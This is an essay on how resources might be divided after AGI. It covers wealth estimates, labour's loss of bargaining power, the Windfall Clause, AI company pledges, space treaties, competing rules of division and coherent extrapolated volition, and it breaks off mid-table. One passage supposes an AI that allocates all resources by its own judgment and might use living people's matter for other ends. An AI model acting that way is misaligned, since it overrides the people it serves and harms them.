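# Dividing resources after AGI: equal shares, fair baselines and bargaining by power

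## What is to be divided and why power matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do nearly all the work that people do. If someone builds it, human labour will probably stop being the main source of income. Most wealth will come instead from what machines need: compute (the chips and data centres that run AI), energy, land, capital such as factories and robots, and eventually the resources of space. How to divide these post-AGI resources is a question for economics and political philosophy as much as for AI policy. Some writers start from what each person has a right to, while others start from what each party could seize.

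OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), a chapter on the long-run economics of AGI, uses a more demanding definition, in which AGI is the know-how for turning compute into every kind of useful work, including physical work and therapy. Restrepo allows that people may still do some jobs because the compute has better uses.

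Some assets that are valuable now would lose their value after AGI. Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays on how AGI would affect ordinary people's position, predicts that landlords and energy companies will earn more than ever, because whoever runs the AI needs what they sell. A café chain, by contrast, depends on its customers' wages and would decline as those wages fell.

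### How much there is

The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projected a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026. The consultancy McKinsey estimates that the world's real assets (real estate, infrastructure, machinery and intellectual property) were worth $620 trillion in 2025. An equal split would give each person about $76,000. McKinsey's larger total of nearly $1.8 quadrillion also includes financial claims such as shares and bonds. Every such claim is somebody else's liability, so dividing the larger total would count the same assets more than once.

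Current holdings are far from equal. McKinsey estimates that 30 percent of the $570 trillion that households own is in the United States, or roughly $500,000 per resident, compared with $51,000 per person elsewhere. All these sums are at today's prices, and McKinsey attributes only a fifth of the growth in household wealth in 2025 to new physical investment. AGI would change the price of almost everything on the list, so although $76,000 is a reasonable measure of what exists now, it is a poor forecast of what a share would be worth.

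Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated how much of the universe people could still reach or influence before its expansion carries the rest away. He found about 20 billion galaxies, which is under 5 percent of those astronomers can observe and a little over two for each person alive. That figure assumes travel at the speed of light. Ships averaging half that speed would get half as far in every direction, which leaves an eighth of the volume and about one galaxy for every three people. The figure also assumes the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion keeps accelerating, and Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on that model. Scott Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on inequality after AGI, counts 400 billion stars in our own galaxy, or nearly fifty for each person.

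Ord estimates the loss from delay at about one part in five billion a year, so waiting a million years would lose about 0.02%. There is therefore no physical reason to hurry. If there is a reason to settle the division early, it is how fast people's bargaining positions might change.

### Why lost work means lost bargaining power

Leverage here means the ability to take or withhold resources if the parties fail to agree. Control of AI, chips or an army gives leverage. Most people's leverage comes from being needed by others.

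Drago and Laine give two reasons why states and companies look after ordinary people. People bring in money as taxpayers and workers, and they can threaten those in power by voting or by revolt. A government that lives on taxes gains from schools, roads and honest courts because these raise what its citizens earn. Companies offer high pay and free meals to staff who could otherwise leave. AGI directly weakens the first reason. It also affects the second, because a ruler whose soldiers and officials are machines no longer needs many people to follow orders.

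Restrepo's model makes the economic half of this exact. Before AGI, compute and human skill multiply one another, in the sense that each is worth little without the other. Once machines can do every task that growth depends on, the two merely add up. In the simplest case, where AI does some of every kind of work, output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's stock of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Competition pays workers A × H and the owners of compute A × Q. Suppose Q is 95, H is 5 and A is 1. Workers earn 5 out of 100. If they all walk out, output drops to 95, and the owners still receive 95. The strike has cost them nothing. In the older, multiplicative economy a general strike takes output to zero and the owners' income goes with it.

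Labour's share of income in the model is H divided by Q + H, and it tends to zero as compute grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, that all the world's computers now perform about 10^21, and that the long-run total could reach 10^54. If replacing a person takes about as much computation as a brain performs, today's computers fall far short of humanity's combined 10^26 or more, but a total of 10^54 would far exceed it.

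Workers can lose leverage without losing pay. Restrepo shows that if compute and skill are the only scarce inputs, total wages after AGI would be at least as high as before. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. A competitive economy already arranges work to maximize output, so moving them into the zone cannot raise the total. They must therefore be producing, and earning, at least that much where they are. If land or energy is also scarce, workers in the zone would have to outbid whoever runs the machines for it, and wages are no longer guaranteed to hold up. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AGI would expand the supply of both. Even if he is right, "we would not be missed", as he puts it, and people's income could be cut off without anyone else suffering.

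Writers usually look to countries that depend on oil or minerals for evidence of how governments treat people whose work they do not need. The record is mixed. The Democratic Republic of Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per head. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Norway, a working democracy long before it found oil, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a public fund. *Position* (2026), which uses the same parallel to argue for taxing AI before governments lose the motive to do so, lists Oman among states where most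 citizens live in abject poverty, but the mortality figures make that hard to believe.

The exceptions limit the argument but do not refute it. Norwegians could vote, and Eibl and Hertog trace Oman's welfare state to a credible threat of revolt, so people in both countries had power over their rulers that did not depend on their labour. Drago and Laine doubt that the Omani route would survive AGI, because automated surveillance could spot a rebellion early and drones could put it down, which would leave only the vote. Alexander thinks it fairly likely that governments will stay in charge and that voters who tolerate large fortunes today will tax them once the rich are "immortal unemployed plutocrats". He is answering a gloomier forecast that if AI does all the work and everyone has equally good AI investment advice, all capital will grow at the same rate, and the initial division of wealth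 will be more or less permanent unless taxes or something else disturbs it.

Workers' share of income is already falling in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put it at 53.0 percent of business output outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) gives a figure of 66.2 percent for the end of 1960 and links the decline to labour's weaker bargaining position. AI does not explain much of the decline. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind it largely predate the AI boom, according to *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026). The series shows that labour's share can fall for decades without AGI, but it gives little indication of how far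 or how fast AGI would lower it.

### Equal claims or division by leverage

One family of proposals gives every living person an equal claim to post-AGI resources, regardless of what that person owns or can threaten. Restrepo mentions one version, which would treat compute as a public resource, like land, and spread its returns widely. A looser version allows unequal shares so long as any deal leaves everyone at least as well off as they would be under some fair starting point. AI companies use language that leans toward these ideas. OpenAI's stated mission is that AGI should benefit "all of humanity", and in its April 2026 principles it wrote of resisting a technology that could "consolidate power in the hands of the few", as Euronews (2026) reported. Neither phrase specifies anyone's share, and the first would arguably be satisfied if everyone got free medicine and one firm got the galaxies.

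The other family expects, or accepts, a division that follows leverage. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to AGI, considers a case in which the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all others combined. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If both care about orders of magnitude, so that going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000, each values the gamble the same as a certain 100 units. Both would therefore do far better with a promise of 5,000 each. However, the split is equal because the odds are equal. Once one side's chance of winning passes about 92 percent, it does better to refuse 5,000 and race. The example also includes only two parties, so the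 roughly 80 percent of humanity who live in neither country have no army or AI in it and get no units.

### Judging a deal

A dispute over an inherited house can help show what the two families of views disagree about. Two sisters, Ruth and Nora, each inherit half of the house. Ruth lives in it and holds the only keys, and going to court would cost Nora more than she could win. If they can't agree, Ruth keeps living there, which is worth $900 a month to her, and Nora gets nothing. This outcome is the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Their aunt might prefer to start from the will, under which each sister would have the house for half the year, worth an average of $450 a month to each. That is a baseline, the starting point for measuring gains and losses, and the aunt chose it on moral grounds.

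Now a tenant offers $2,000 a month, and Ruth proposes to keep $1,700 and give Nora $300. Compared with the disagreement point, Ruth gains $800 and Nora gains $300, so the proposal is a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. It is not a Pareto improvement over the aunt's baseline, because Nora loses $150. No further facts about the house will settle which comparison to use. Some splits satisfy both. If Ruth takes between $900 and $1,550, she gets at least as much as she would without a deal, and Nora still gets at least $450. If the tenant had offered only $1,200, no split would have satisfied both.

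The larger case has the same ambiguity. In Forethought's basic argument for early deals, the parties gain and nobody else is hurt. Third countries are no worse off under a US–Chinese split than if one of the two had won everything, but compared with a baseline that gives them a share, they lose nearly all of that share.

### What has to hold, and the order of choices

The question of how to divide resources assumes that AI obeys some human arrangement, whether an owner's instructions, a statute or a treaty. If it obeys none, people have nothing to divide. Alexander expects companies and governments each to want AI that obeys them, and thinks neither is likely to tell it to act on its own moral judgment. Some people doubt that property would mean much after superintelligence even if AI does obey, but anyone drafting a plan to divide resources has to assume that AI will follow someone's rules.

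On that supposition there are nine choices to make, and most of them lean on an earlier one:

1. State the principle, and what a promise to benefit all humanity commits its makers to.
2. Count the claimants, meaning the people or other beings with a title to a share. No one can work out a share per head before this.
3. Choose a measure of equality, since equal acreage is not equal value and people want different things.
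4. Pick a bargaining rule that selects one division from all those the parties could accept.
5. Set the baseline, which may be the disagreement point or something fairer.
6. Win the agreement of those with leverage, which requires an estimate of who they are.
7. Decide the form of the shares, for instance an income, a stake in a fund or a title to particular resources.
8. Decide whether holders may sell, pledge or give away what they receive.
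9. Provide an enforcer able to uphold the shares against those who would take more. If none is available, go back to step 6 and offer the powerful better terms.

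## What common-good principles require

A common-good principle holds that people should develop advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity. Philosophers and AI companies have written several, and treaties on space and the deep seabed contain similar language about natural resources. These texts use similar wording but impose different obligations. A principle may guarantee everyone a minimum, or floor, promise equal shares, or offer only a say in a division to be worked out later.

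### Bostrom's common good principle

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the common good principle in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) should be developed only to benefit all of humanity and serve "widely shared ethical ideals". One candidate for those ideals is coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

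The principle limits what developers may aim at but, like OpenAI's mission, doesn't specify how much anyone should receive. Bostrom sketched a more definite scheme to show that a company could accept the principle and still make money. Shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and anything above it would go to all of humanity, either evenly or by some other universal moral standard. An even split would give everyone an equal share of the excess, but Bostrom offered it as an example, and the principle doesn't require it. His more recent open investment model would let people anywhere buy shares in the company building AGI, but it gives nothing to those with no money to invest.

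### Universal benefit, magnanimity and continuity

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) proposed more specific criteria, meant to appeal to people with very different politics and to powerful actors with private interests. The criteria therefore indicate which direction policy should move from a reader's starting position, but not how far. Three of them concern allocation.

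Under the first principle, universal benefit, everyone alive at the transition to superintelligence should get some share of the gains, because everyone is exposed to the risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI could die if the transition goes wrong, and nobody asked for her consent. She couldn't be compensated after a catastrophe, since nobody would be left to compensate, so fairness requires that she get a "commensurate" part of the benefits if the transition goes well.

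This argument doesn't depend on her wealth or her country's military power. She could lose her life, as could any shareholder in San Francisco, which suggests roughly equal compensation per person. However, the criterion only guarantees "some share", and the size of that share depends heavily on how the risk is priced. Economists often value safety by what people would pay for it, and poor people can pay less, so this method would make compensation depend on existing wealth again.

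The second criterion is epsilon-magnanimity, named after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. If a tiny fraction of total resources could satisfy some widely acceptable aim, such as ending poverty, someone should spend it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5 percent of it would pay every person $40,000 a year. With today's 8.2 billion people, world output would have to be about $6.6 quadrillion, roughly eighty times the $81 trillion they give for 2017. A state that rich could transform poor people's lives by giving away 0.1 percent of its income, so raising its giving from nothing to 0.1 percent matters far more than raising it from 0.1 to 10 percent.

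This is a good argument for a floor in food, medicine and housing, where a person can have enough. It works less well for political influence or land in a particular city, because how much of these a person can get depends on what others can spend. Someone with $40,000 in a world where the average is $800,000 would be comfortable but would be outbid for goods like these.

Continuity, the third criterion, partly means keeping order so that institutions survive long enough for people to make deals and set up safety nets. It is also meant to limit two kinds of upheaval, concentration and permutation. Concentration means that wealth and influence become more unequal, with one owner of everything as the extreme. Permutation means that future wealth becomes less correlated with present wealth.

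Counting permutation against a division of resources gives weight to existing power. If everyone received an equal share of post-AGI resources, concentration would disappear and universal benefit would be satisfied. But people's present wealth would no longer predict their future wealth, so the reform would be a large disruption as measured by permutation. A division in exact proportion to current wealth would involve no permutation, but it would leave a person who owns nothing with nothing, which universal benefit rules out.

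Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that continuity favors present holders. They write that someone might dislike shifts in the distribution of resources "simply because one expects to be among the losers", and they note that if everybody swapped places at random, the poor could expect to gain at the expense of incumbent elites. Continuity also protects ordinary people, since a single firm ending up with everything would badly violate it. Still, anyone drafting a division should treat continuity as a concession to present holders and decide openly how much weight to give it.

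### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues made the most exact of these proposals in *The Windfall Clause* (2019). Well before it had any serious prospect of enormous profits, an AI company would promise to donate part of them if they came. The rates work like income tax brackets, with thresholds set as fractions of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. *The Windfall Clause* gives the example of a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

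| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on profit in the bracket | Profit in the bracket | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The firm owes $488.12 billion, a little under 10 percent of its profit. Split evenly among 8.2 billion people, that is about $60 each. The rates are never close to confiscatory. Even a firm whose profits equalled world output would pay 47 percent of them.

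A company that signs early gives up very little in expectation. Using a discount rate of about 10 percent, O'Keefe and colleagues put the present cost at $649 million for a firm that in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of reaching such profits by 2060 and would then owe the same sum every year forever. (Discounting at exactly 10 percent gives nearer $1 billion, which doesn't affect the argument.) They also argue that this low cost lets directors sign without betraying shareholders, because American courts judge a corporate gift by what managers could expect when they made it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds that the clause might improve safety, because companies that have all pledged part of the winnings have less to gain from winning the race.

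That argument gets weaker as AGI gets closer. A company that investors value at close to a trillion dollars has a much better chance of a windfall than the firm in the example, so its directors would be giving away something valuable.

The clause also does not specify who would receive the money or guarantee anyone an equal payment. O'Keefe and colleagues want distributors to be effective, accountable and legitimate, and to keep AI developers comfortable enough to sign. They concede that taxation might be better overall, but argue that the clause needs the consent of a few firms instead of a political majority, and that the money could cross borders, which tax revenue seldom does. They also worry that firms would use accounting tricks to avoid paying, or simply refuse.

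### What AI companies have promised

OpenAI's mission statement once came close to calling for equal shares. The statement for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) found in OpenAI's filings, included the aim that AI's benefits be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The current mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, does not mention even distribution.

OpenAI's charter, which sets out how it would pursue its mission, makes stronger commitments about duty than about shares. OpenAI promises to use any influence over AGI "for the benefit of all" and states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, is legally bound to put another party's interests first. OpenAI also promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and help it instead.

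The charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, but its standing is unclear. In June, OpenAI (2026) named five principles as the guide to its work, which its chief executive, Altman (2026), had published as *Our principles*. They include neither the charter's duty to humanity nor its promise to stop competing. The principle on prosperity hopes that "everyone can have an excellent life", which sounds like a floor, and suggests that governments "may need to consider new economic models" to get there. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argues that OpenAI's founding documents create a duty to the public that courts can enforce. Even if so, a court would have to decide what benefiting humanity means, and Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* urged the company to write a definition into its articles of incorporation.

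OpenAI's ownership structure is more informative than its principles. The company used to cap investors' returns and send everything above the cap to its nonprofit, which made the cap a kind of windfall clause. A restructuring in October 2025 removed the cap. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all holders now own ordinary stock and share proportionally in any increase in its value. At the time of the restructuring, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 percent, Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation will get more stock if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

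The OpenAI Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, or $20 for each person alive, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or half a cent per person. That figure is a poor guide to its future giving, because the Foundation began the year with only $14 million and has since committed $1 billion. But its board chooses the recipients, and nobody can demand a $20 share.

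Anthropic's plan has the same gap. In *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026), the company announced that it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a fund if stockholders approved. The board may add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. At a valuation of about $1 trillion, 5 percent is worth some $50 billion, or $6 per person worldwide. The fund, a company wholly owned by Anthropic, "might explore" payments to particular groups. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor interviewed in Pollard and Grantham-Philips's *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026), called the plan a commitment to "yet-to-be-specified wider goals".

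### Space and the deep seabed

Governments have been making promises of this kind for sixty years, about places that nobody could yet exploit.

| Agreement | Key wording | Parties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Exploration and use of space are "the province of all mankind" | 116, including the United States, Russia and China |
| Moon Agreement (1979) | The Moon's natural resources are "the common heritage of mankind" | 17 after Saudi Arabia left in 2024; none of those three |
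| Law of the Sea Convention (1982) | The seabed beyond national limits and its minerals are "the common heritage of mankind" | About 170, but not the United States |

The count of 116 comes from NTI's *Outer Space Treaty* page, last updated in April 2026. The treaty has the weakest terms of the three. Its phrase "province of all mankind" refers to exploring and using space, and gives nobody a claim to what explorers find. States may not claim territory in space, but since 2015 American law has let US companies own what they extract. LegaCarta notes that the treaty has no enforcement provisions, only a consultation procedure for when one state fears harm from another's activities.

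The other two agreements apply common ownership to the resources themselves. Parties to the Moon Agreement undertake to set up a regime for mining when it is about to become feasible, with "equitable sharing" of the benefits. The shares need not be equal. The regime would give special consideration to poor countries and to those that had contributed to exploring the Moon, so both need and power would count. Few states have joined the agreement, and no country with a large space programme of its own has ratified it.

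The seabed agreement went furthest, because it created an institution, the International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining and is supposed to share the income equitably. Every member state has one vote in its assembly, so Nauru, with about 12,000 people, has the same voting power there as India. Industrial countries mostly stayed out until a second agreement in 1994 loosened the terms for mining companies, and the United States has never joined.

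None of these agreements has yet produced any mining income to share. The nearest thing to a dividend from the Moon is the tiny rock fragments that President Nixon gave to 135 countries, without any obligation to do so. The Authority has issued 31 contracts for seabed exploration, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). It still has no rules for commercial mining, and its council put them off again in July, as Eco-Business reported.

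There has been nothing to share so far, so it would be unfair to say the sharing rules failed. Their first real test has now begun, and it is going badly. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) describes how the United States has started to license the recovery of metal-rich nodules from the Pacific seabed under its own law, outside the Authority. Legal scholars disagree about whether a country outside the convention can gain good title to the nodules. The parallel with the Windfall Clause is uncomfortable, because both are promises to share that are easy to make while the resource is out of reach and come under pressure when somebody can take it.

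### What each promise would pay

In the world imagined above, output is $6.56 quadrillion a year, or $800,000 for each of 8.2 billion people. Suppose half of output is AI companies' profit, and the money from the Windfall Clause is shared equally among everyone, which the clause does not require.

| Promise | Type | Yearly payment per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal division of all output | Equal share | $800,000 |
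| Bostrom's example, with a ceiling of $1 trillion per firm | Equal share of the excess | About $400,000 |
| Windfall Clause, one firm earns all the profit | Fixed total, recipients open | $174,000 |
| Windfall Clause, ten firms of equal size | Fixed total, recipients open | $65,000 |
| Magnanimity, at 5% of output | Floor | $40,000 |
| Windfall Clause, fifty firms of equal size | Fixed total, recipients open | $3,600 |
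| Moon and seabed agreements | A say, held by governments | No set amount |
| Outer Space Treaty | Consultation between governments | No set amount |
| OpenAI's mission, Anthropic's fund | Not even a say | No set amount |

Universal benefit is one of the principles that set a floor, though it doesn't specify how high. Continuity alone guarantees no payment. If the same output were divided in proportion to today's household wealth, residents of the United States would average about $5.8 million a year and people elsewhere a little under $600,000, but people who now own nothing would receive nothing.

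Payouts under the Windfall Clause vary because each firm's rate bracket depends on its size relative to the world economy. Fifty firms with 1 percent of output each would together owe about a fiftieth of what a single firm would owe on the same total profit. A real clause would have to treat companies under common control as one firm. Otherwise, the cheapest way to avoid paying would be to split up on paper. Even with that rule, if competition kept AI companies small, they could have vast combined profits while the clause paid people less than a tenth of the $40,000 floor.

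## Choosing a rule of division and counting the claimants

A promise to benefit everyone is vague until someone specifies how to divide the benefits and who counts as a claimant. Writers on the subject mostly argue about the rule of division, but several of their disagreements turn out to be about who counts.

### Four rules

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, compared four rules in a post on the forum LessWrong. He assumed that superintelligence arrives safely and judged each rule both by the future it would produce and by how people would behave now if they expected that rule to be used.

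Division by present control gives people future resources in proportion to what they control today, especially AI. It is the default if existing property law stays in force and the profits of AI go to its owners. In another version, each party gets what it could win in a fight. Hubinger objects on moral grounds that everything then depends on whether a few owners happen to use their wealth well. He also thinks the rule rewards the wrong behaviour, because people who expect it will try to gain control of AI instead of trying to make it safe. In *evhub's shortform*, he later added that competition could drive out the better owners, because the wealth of an owner who spends money on anybody's well-being grows more slowly than that of one who spends it all on acquiring more resources.

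Equal division gives every living person the same share. Hubinger expects a moral catastrophe under this rule too, because people alive today would become oligarchs over everyone born later and could lock in their values permanently. The rule also rewards anyone who spreads an ideology or raises many children in it, since each new adherent brings another share.

If the division is left to an aligned AI's judgment, the AI controls all resources and spends them wherever they do the most good, giving existing people no priority. Hubinger thinks this is in some sense the right thing to do, but he has practical reservations, because the rule gives people no reason to behave better now and they might never agree to it. One commenter thought the rule would create bad incentives, since an AI with no special regard for living people might decide to use their matter to make something happier, which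 would give selfish people good reason to stop it.

Division by contribution gives people resources according to how much good their past actions turned out to do. Hubinger thinks it gives the best incentives of the four rules. He objects to it on moral grounds because a person who did a great deal of good before AGI may do none with a galaxy afterwards.

Hubinger would combine AI judgment with rewards for contribution and let an aligned superintelligence work out the details. But people would still have to choose a rule, because somebody has to build that AI and decide whose wishes it consults.

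### Who pays for impartial aims

Another commenter defended equal division, arguing that people who want resources to go wherever they do the most good can use their own shares that way. If they claimed everyone's share, the commenter said, they would be using other people's resources to serve their own philosophy, and those people would have reason to retaliate. The commenter also saw little danger of groups racing to multiply their adherents, because too little time remains before superintelligence for such a race to matter, and people could agree not to race.

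This is a good reply to someone who wants public money for a cause, but it is much weaker when the beneficiary has a claim of their own. If a child born in 2090 is entitled to a share, that share is owed to her and can't be left to the generosity of people who feel impartial. So the reply succeeds only if the living are the only claimants.

Equal division might also waste less than Hubinger fears. One reader, replying to him, guessed that equal property rights in other galaxies, combined with ordinary markets, would achieve a fifth or a tenth as much as the best possible use. The guess assumes that perhaps one person in ten would think carefully about what to do with their share. Losing 80 or 90 percent would be an enormous loss, but it is measured against an ideal that nobody knows how to reach.

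The incentives that Hubinger praised in division by contribution have a flaw. A commenter gave the example of someone who can either run a risky project himself, with a 10 percent chance of saving the world and a 90 percent chance that everyone dies, or stand aside for somebody else whose chance of success is 15 percent. Everyone should want him to stand aside. But if he runs the project and it succeeds, he is rewarded for saving the world, and if it fails, nobody is left to punish him. The rule therefore encourages him to run it himself.

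Suppose he cares only about his own resources and values them in proportion to their size. He will gamble whenever the saviour's share is more than one and a half times an ordinary share, because 10 percent of 1.5 equals 15 percent of 1. A rule that gave the saviour a thousand ordinary shares would give him a far stronger incentive to gamble. The commenter suggested a low cap on rewards, so that someone who saves the world receives about as much as someone who is unusually helpful. Judges could also reward people for the good their actions could reasonably have been expected to do, whatever happened afterwards, but they would then have to work out what each person knew and believed at the time.

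### Nobody made the land or the stars

The case for equal claims is older than AI. Thomas Paine argued in *Agrarian Justice* (1797) that the uncultivated earth was the common property of the human race and that a farmer owns only the improvements he makes. He concluded that landowners owe everyone else rent for the land. He wanted a national fund to pay £15 to each person at 21 and £10 a year to everyone from the age of 50.

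Two modern philosophers have built on the same idea while accepting that people fully own themselves. Hillel Steiner, in *An Essay on Rights* (1994), argued that whoever holds natural resources owes their unimproved value to a global fund in which everyone has an equal share. Michael Otsuka, in *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), would let people take unowned resources only if they leave enough for everyone else to take an equally good share.

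The argument applies much better to post-AGI resources that nobody made, such as sunlight, iron ore and the Andromeda galaxy, than to chips and data centres, which people made. If a data centre worth $10 billion stands on land worth $50 million, Steiner's fund could charge rent mainly on the land. Equal claims to nature would therefore redistribute little of what AI companies own now, but nearly everything in space.

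In his *Second Treatise* (1689), John Locke began from the same premise, that God gave the earth "to Mankind in common", but went on to defend private property. He argued that people own their labour, so when they mix it with something in nature they come to own that too, provided they leave "enough, and as good" for others. They needn't ask permission, he argued, because anyone who waited for all mankind to consent would starve. He also appealed to desert, the idea that people should get what their efforts merit, by claiming that God meant the world for the industrious.

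Desert is hard to apply once machines do the work. Locke counted the turf that his servant cut as his own property, and by the same reasoning the owner of a robot owns whatever the robot digs up. Whoever has the most machines then mixes the most labour with nature, so a theory about effort ends up dividing resources by present control. Desert does give the people who build safe AGI a claim to a large reward, but not to everything their machines can reach.

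In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick questioned how much a person comes to own by mixing labour with something. He asked whether an astronaut who clears a place on Mars comes to own the plot, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. He relied more on a loose version of Locke's proviso, under which people may take a thing if this leaves nobody worse off than if it had stayed open to all.

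Claiming a distant galaxy easily passes that test, because most people could never have used it, but claiming the solar system's resources may not. According to the essay *How to make the future better*, those unclaimed resources could give one country or company a billion times the energy that Earth gets from the sun, enough to outgrow and dominate everyone else without a war. People dominated in this way would be worse off than if nobody had taken anything. So even on Nozick's terms, there is a good case against first come, first served within the solar system. For distant galaxies, the dispute is about whether leaving people no worse off is enough, which depends on the choice of baseline.

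### Equal weight in coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, arrived at equal treatment by asking a different question, which was what to tell a superintelligence to do when its programmers might be badly wrong about morality. He proposed that it work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense Fred wants box B.

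The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes largely agree. The strength and clarity of a preference would count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If humanity turned out to want nothing coherent, the AI would shut down safely.

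In Yudkowsky's proposal, every living person counts equally in the extrapolation. He writes that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". One of his reasons is that any other weighting would give people a motive to fight over the starting conditions. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled and cautious enough to build such an AI, and asks what advice they might accept from an outsider. They would ignore a request to count only Americans, just as an American team would ignore a request to count only Muslims. But each side could ask the other to count everyone, and the other might accept.

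Yudkowsky also considers Dennis, who sincerely believes that fairness requires him to own the world. Yudkowsky would strike advisers' own names from their advice, and none of them has a reason to name Dennis, so equal weight remains.

This removes a motive to fight, but only for people who would accept parity. Yudkowsky sets aside projects run by people like Dennis, and says he doesn't know whether the other projects would still have something to fight about. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, complained that Yudkowsky had discounted the politics that come before superintelligence.

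A commenter on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, argued that if the aim is to prevent conflict, the natural rule is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. Equal weight would drastically cut the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, the people best placed to obstruct it. The commenter is right that peace and equality are separate aims, although supporters of equal weight hope it will be a focal point on which rivals can settle.

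Arbital also describes a safeguard that doesn't weight everyone equally. The AI would extrapolate the wishes of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by contribution, and let that group accept or reject the equal-weight result but not amend it. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out any part of anyone's extrapolated self that would ignore other people's welfare if it had the power. If they rejected the second result too, the AI would shut down.

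Giving everyone an equal voice doesn't guarantee them an equal share, or any share. Yudkowsky concedes that if 80 percent of humanity were selfish, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. He still refuses to include a bill of rights because he expects he would get some of the rights wrong. Anyone who wants to guarantee a minimum share will have to add it separately.

### People not yet born

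Yudkowsky counts only people now alive as claimants. The unborn, the dead and animals have no weight of their own, but living people can use theirs on behalf of any of them, and can vote to add claimants. Arbital includes living people who have no power, such as infants and uncontacted tribes, mainly because ignoring them would be unkind and because they will be present in the future that the AI shapes. The second reason applies at least as well to people born in 2090, who will be present for more of that future.

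The stronger reason for leaving future people off the list is that nobody can count them. Their number depends on the division, because someone who receives a galaxy may fill it with people. If they all had equal claims in advance, trustees would have to hold back nearly everything for a population of unknown size.

Steiner denies that future people can have rights against the living, because on his theory a right gives its holder a choice, and people who don't exist can't make choices. Otsuka lets each generation use its holdings for life but requires that resources at least as valuable become unowned again when it dies, so the next generation can take equal shares. If medicine after AGI let the first generation live for thousands of years, their successors would wait a very long time for those shares. A drafter could keep Otsuka's idea by setting fixed dates for returning part of each share.

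Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, express shares as fractions, so they don't have to guess how many claimants there will be. They tentatively suggest that everyone should have at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe and, with less confidence, that humanity as it now exists should control around 10 percent of all resources, broadly distributed. They also think past generations should probably get some consideration, such as more than 1 percent of whatever humanity receives, for instance to carry out their wishes. These fractions leave most of the universe for claimants who don't exist yet.

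### Copies of one person

If software can run a human mind, it can also run copies of that mind. *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong post about democracy among such minds, raised the question of what happens to "one person, one vote" when one person can be copied repeatedly. Paying each person an equal amount raises the same problem.

Suppose a settlement of 1,000 people has a fund that pays out $100 million a year in equal shares. One resident, Ada, makes 1,000 copies of herself. A per-head rule counts each copy as a new claimant. A per-lineage rule gives one share to each original resident, and that resident's copies have to divide it.

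| | Before copying | After, per head | After, per lineage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
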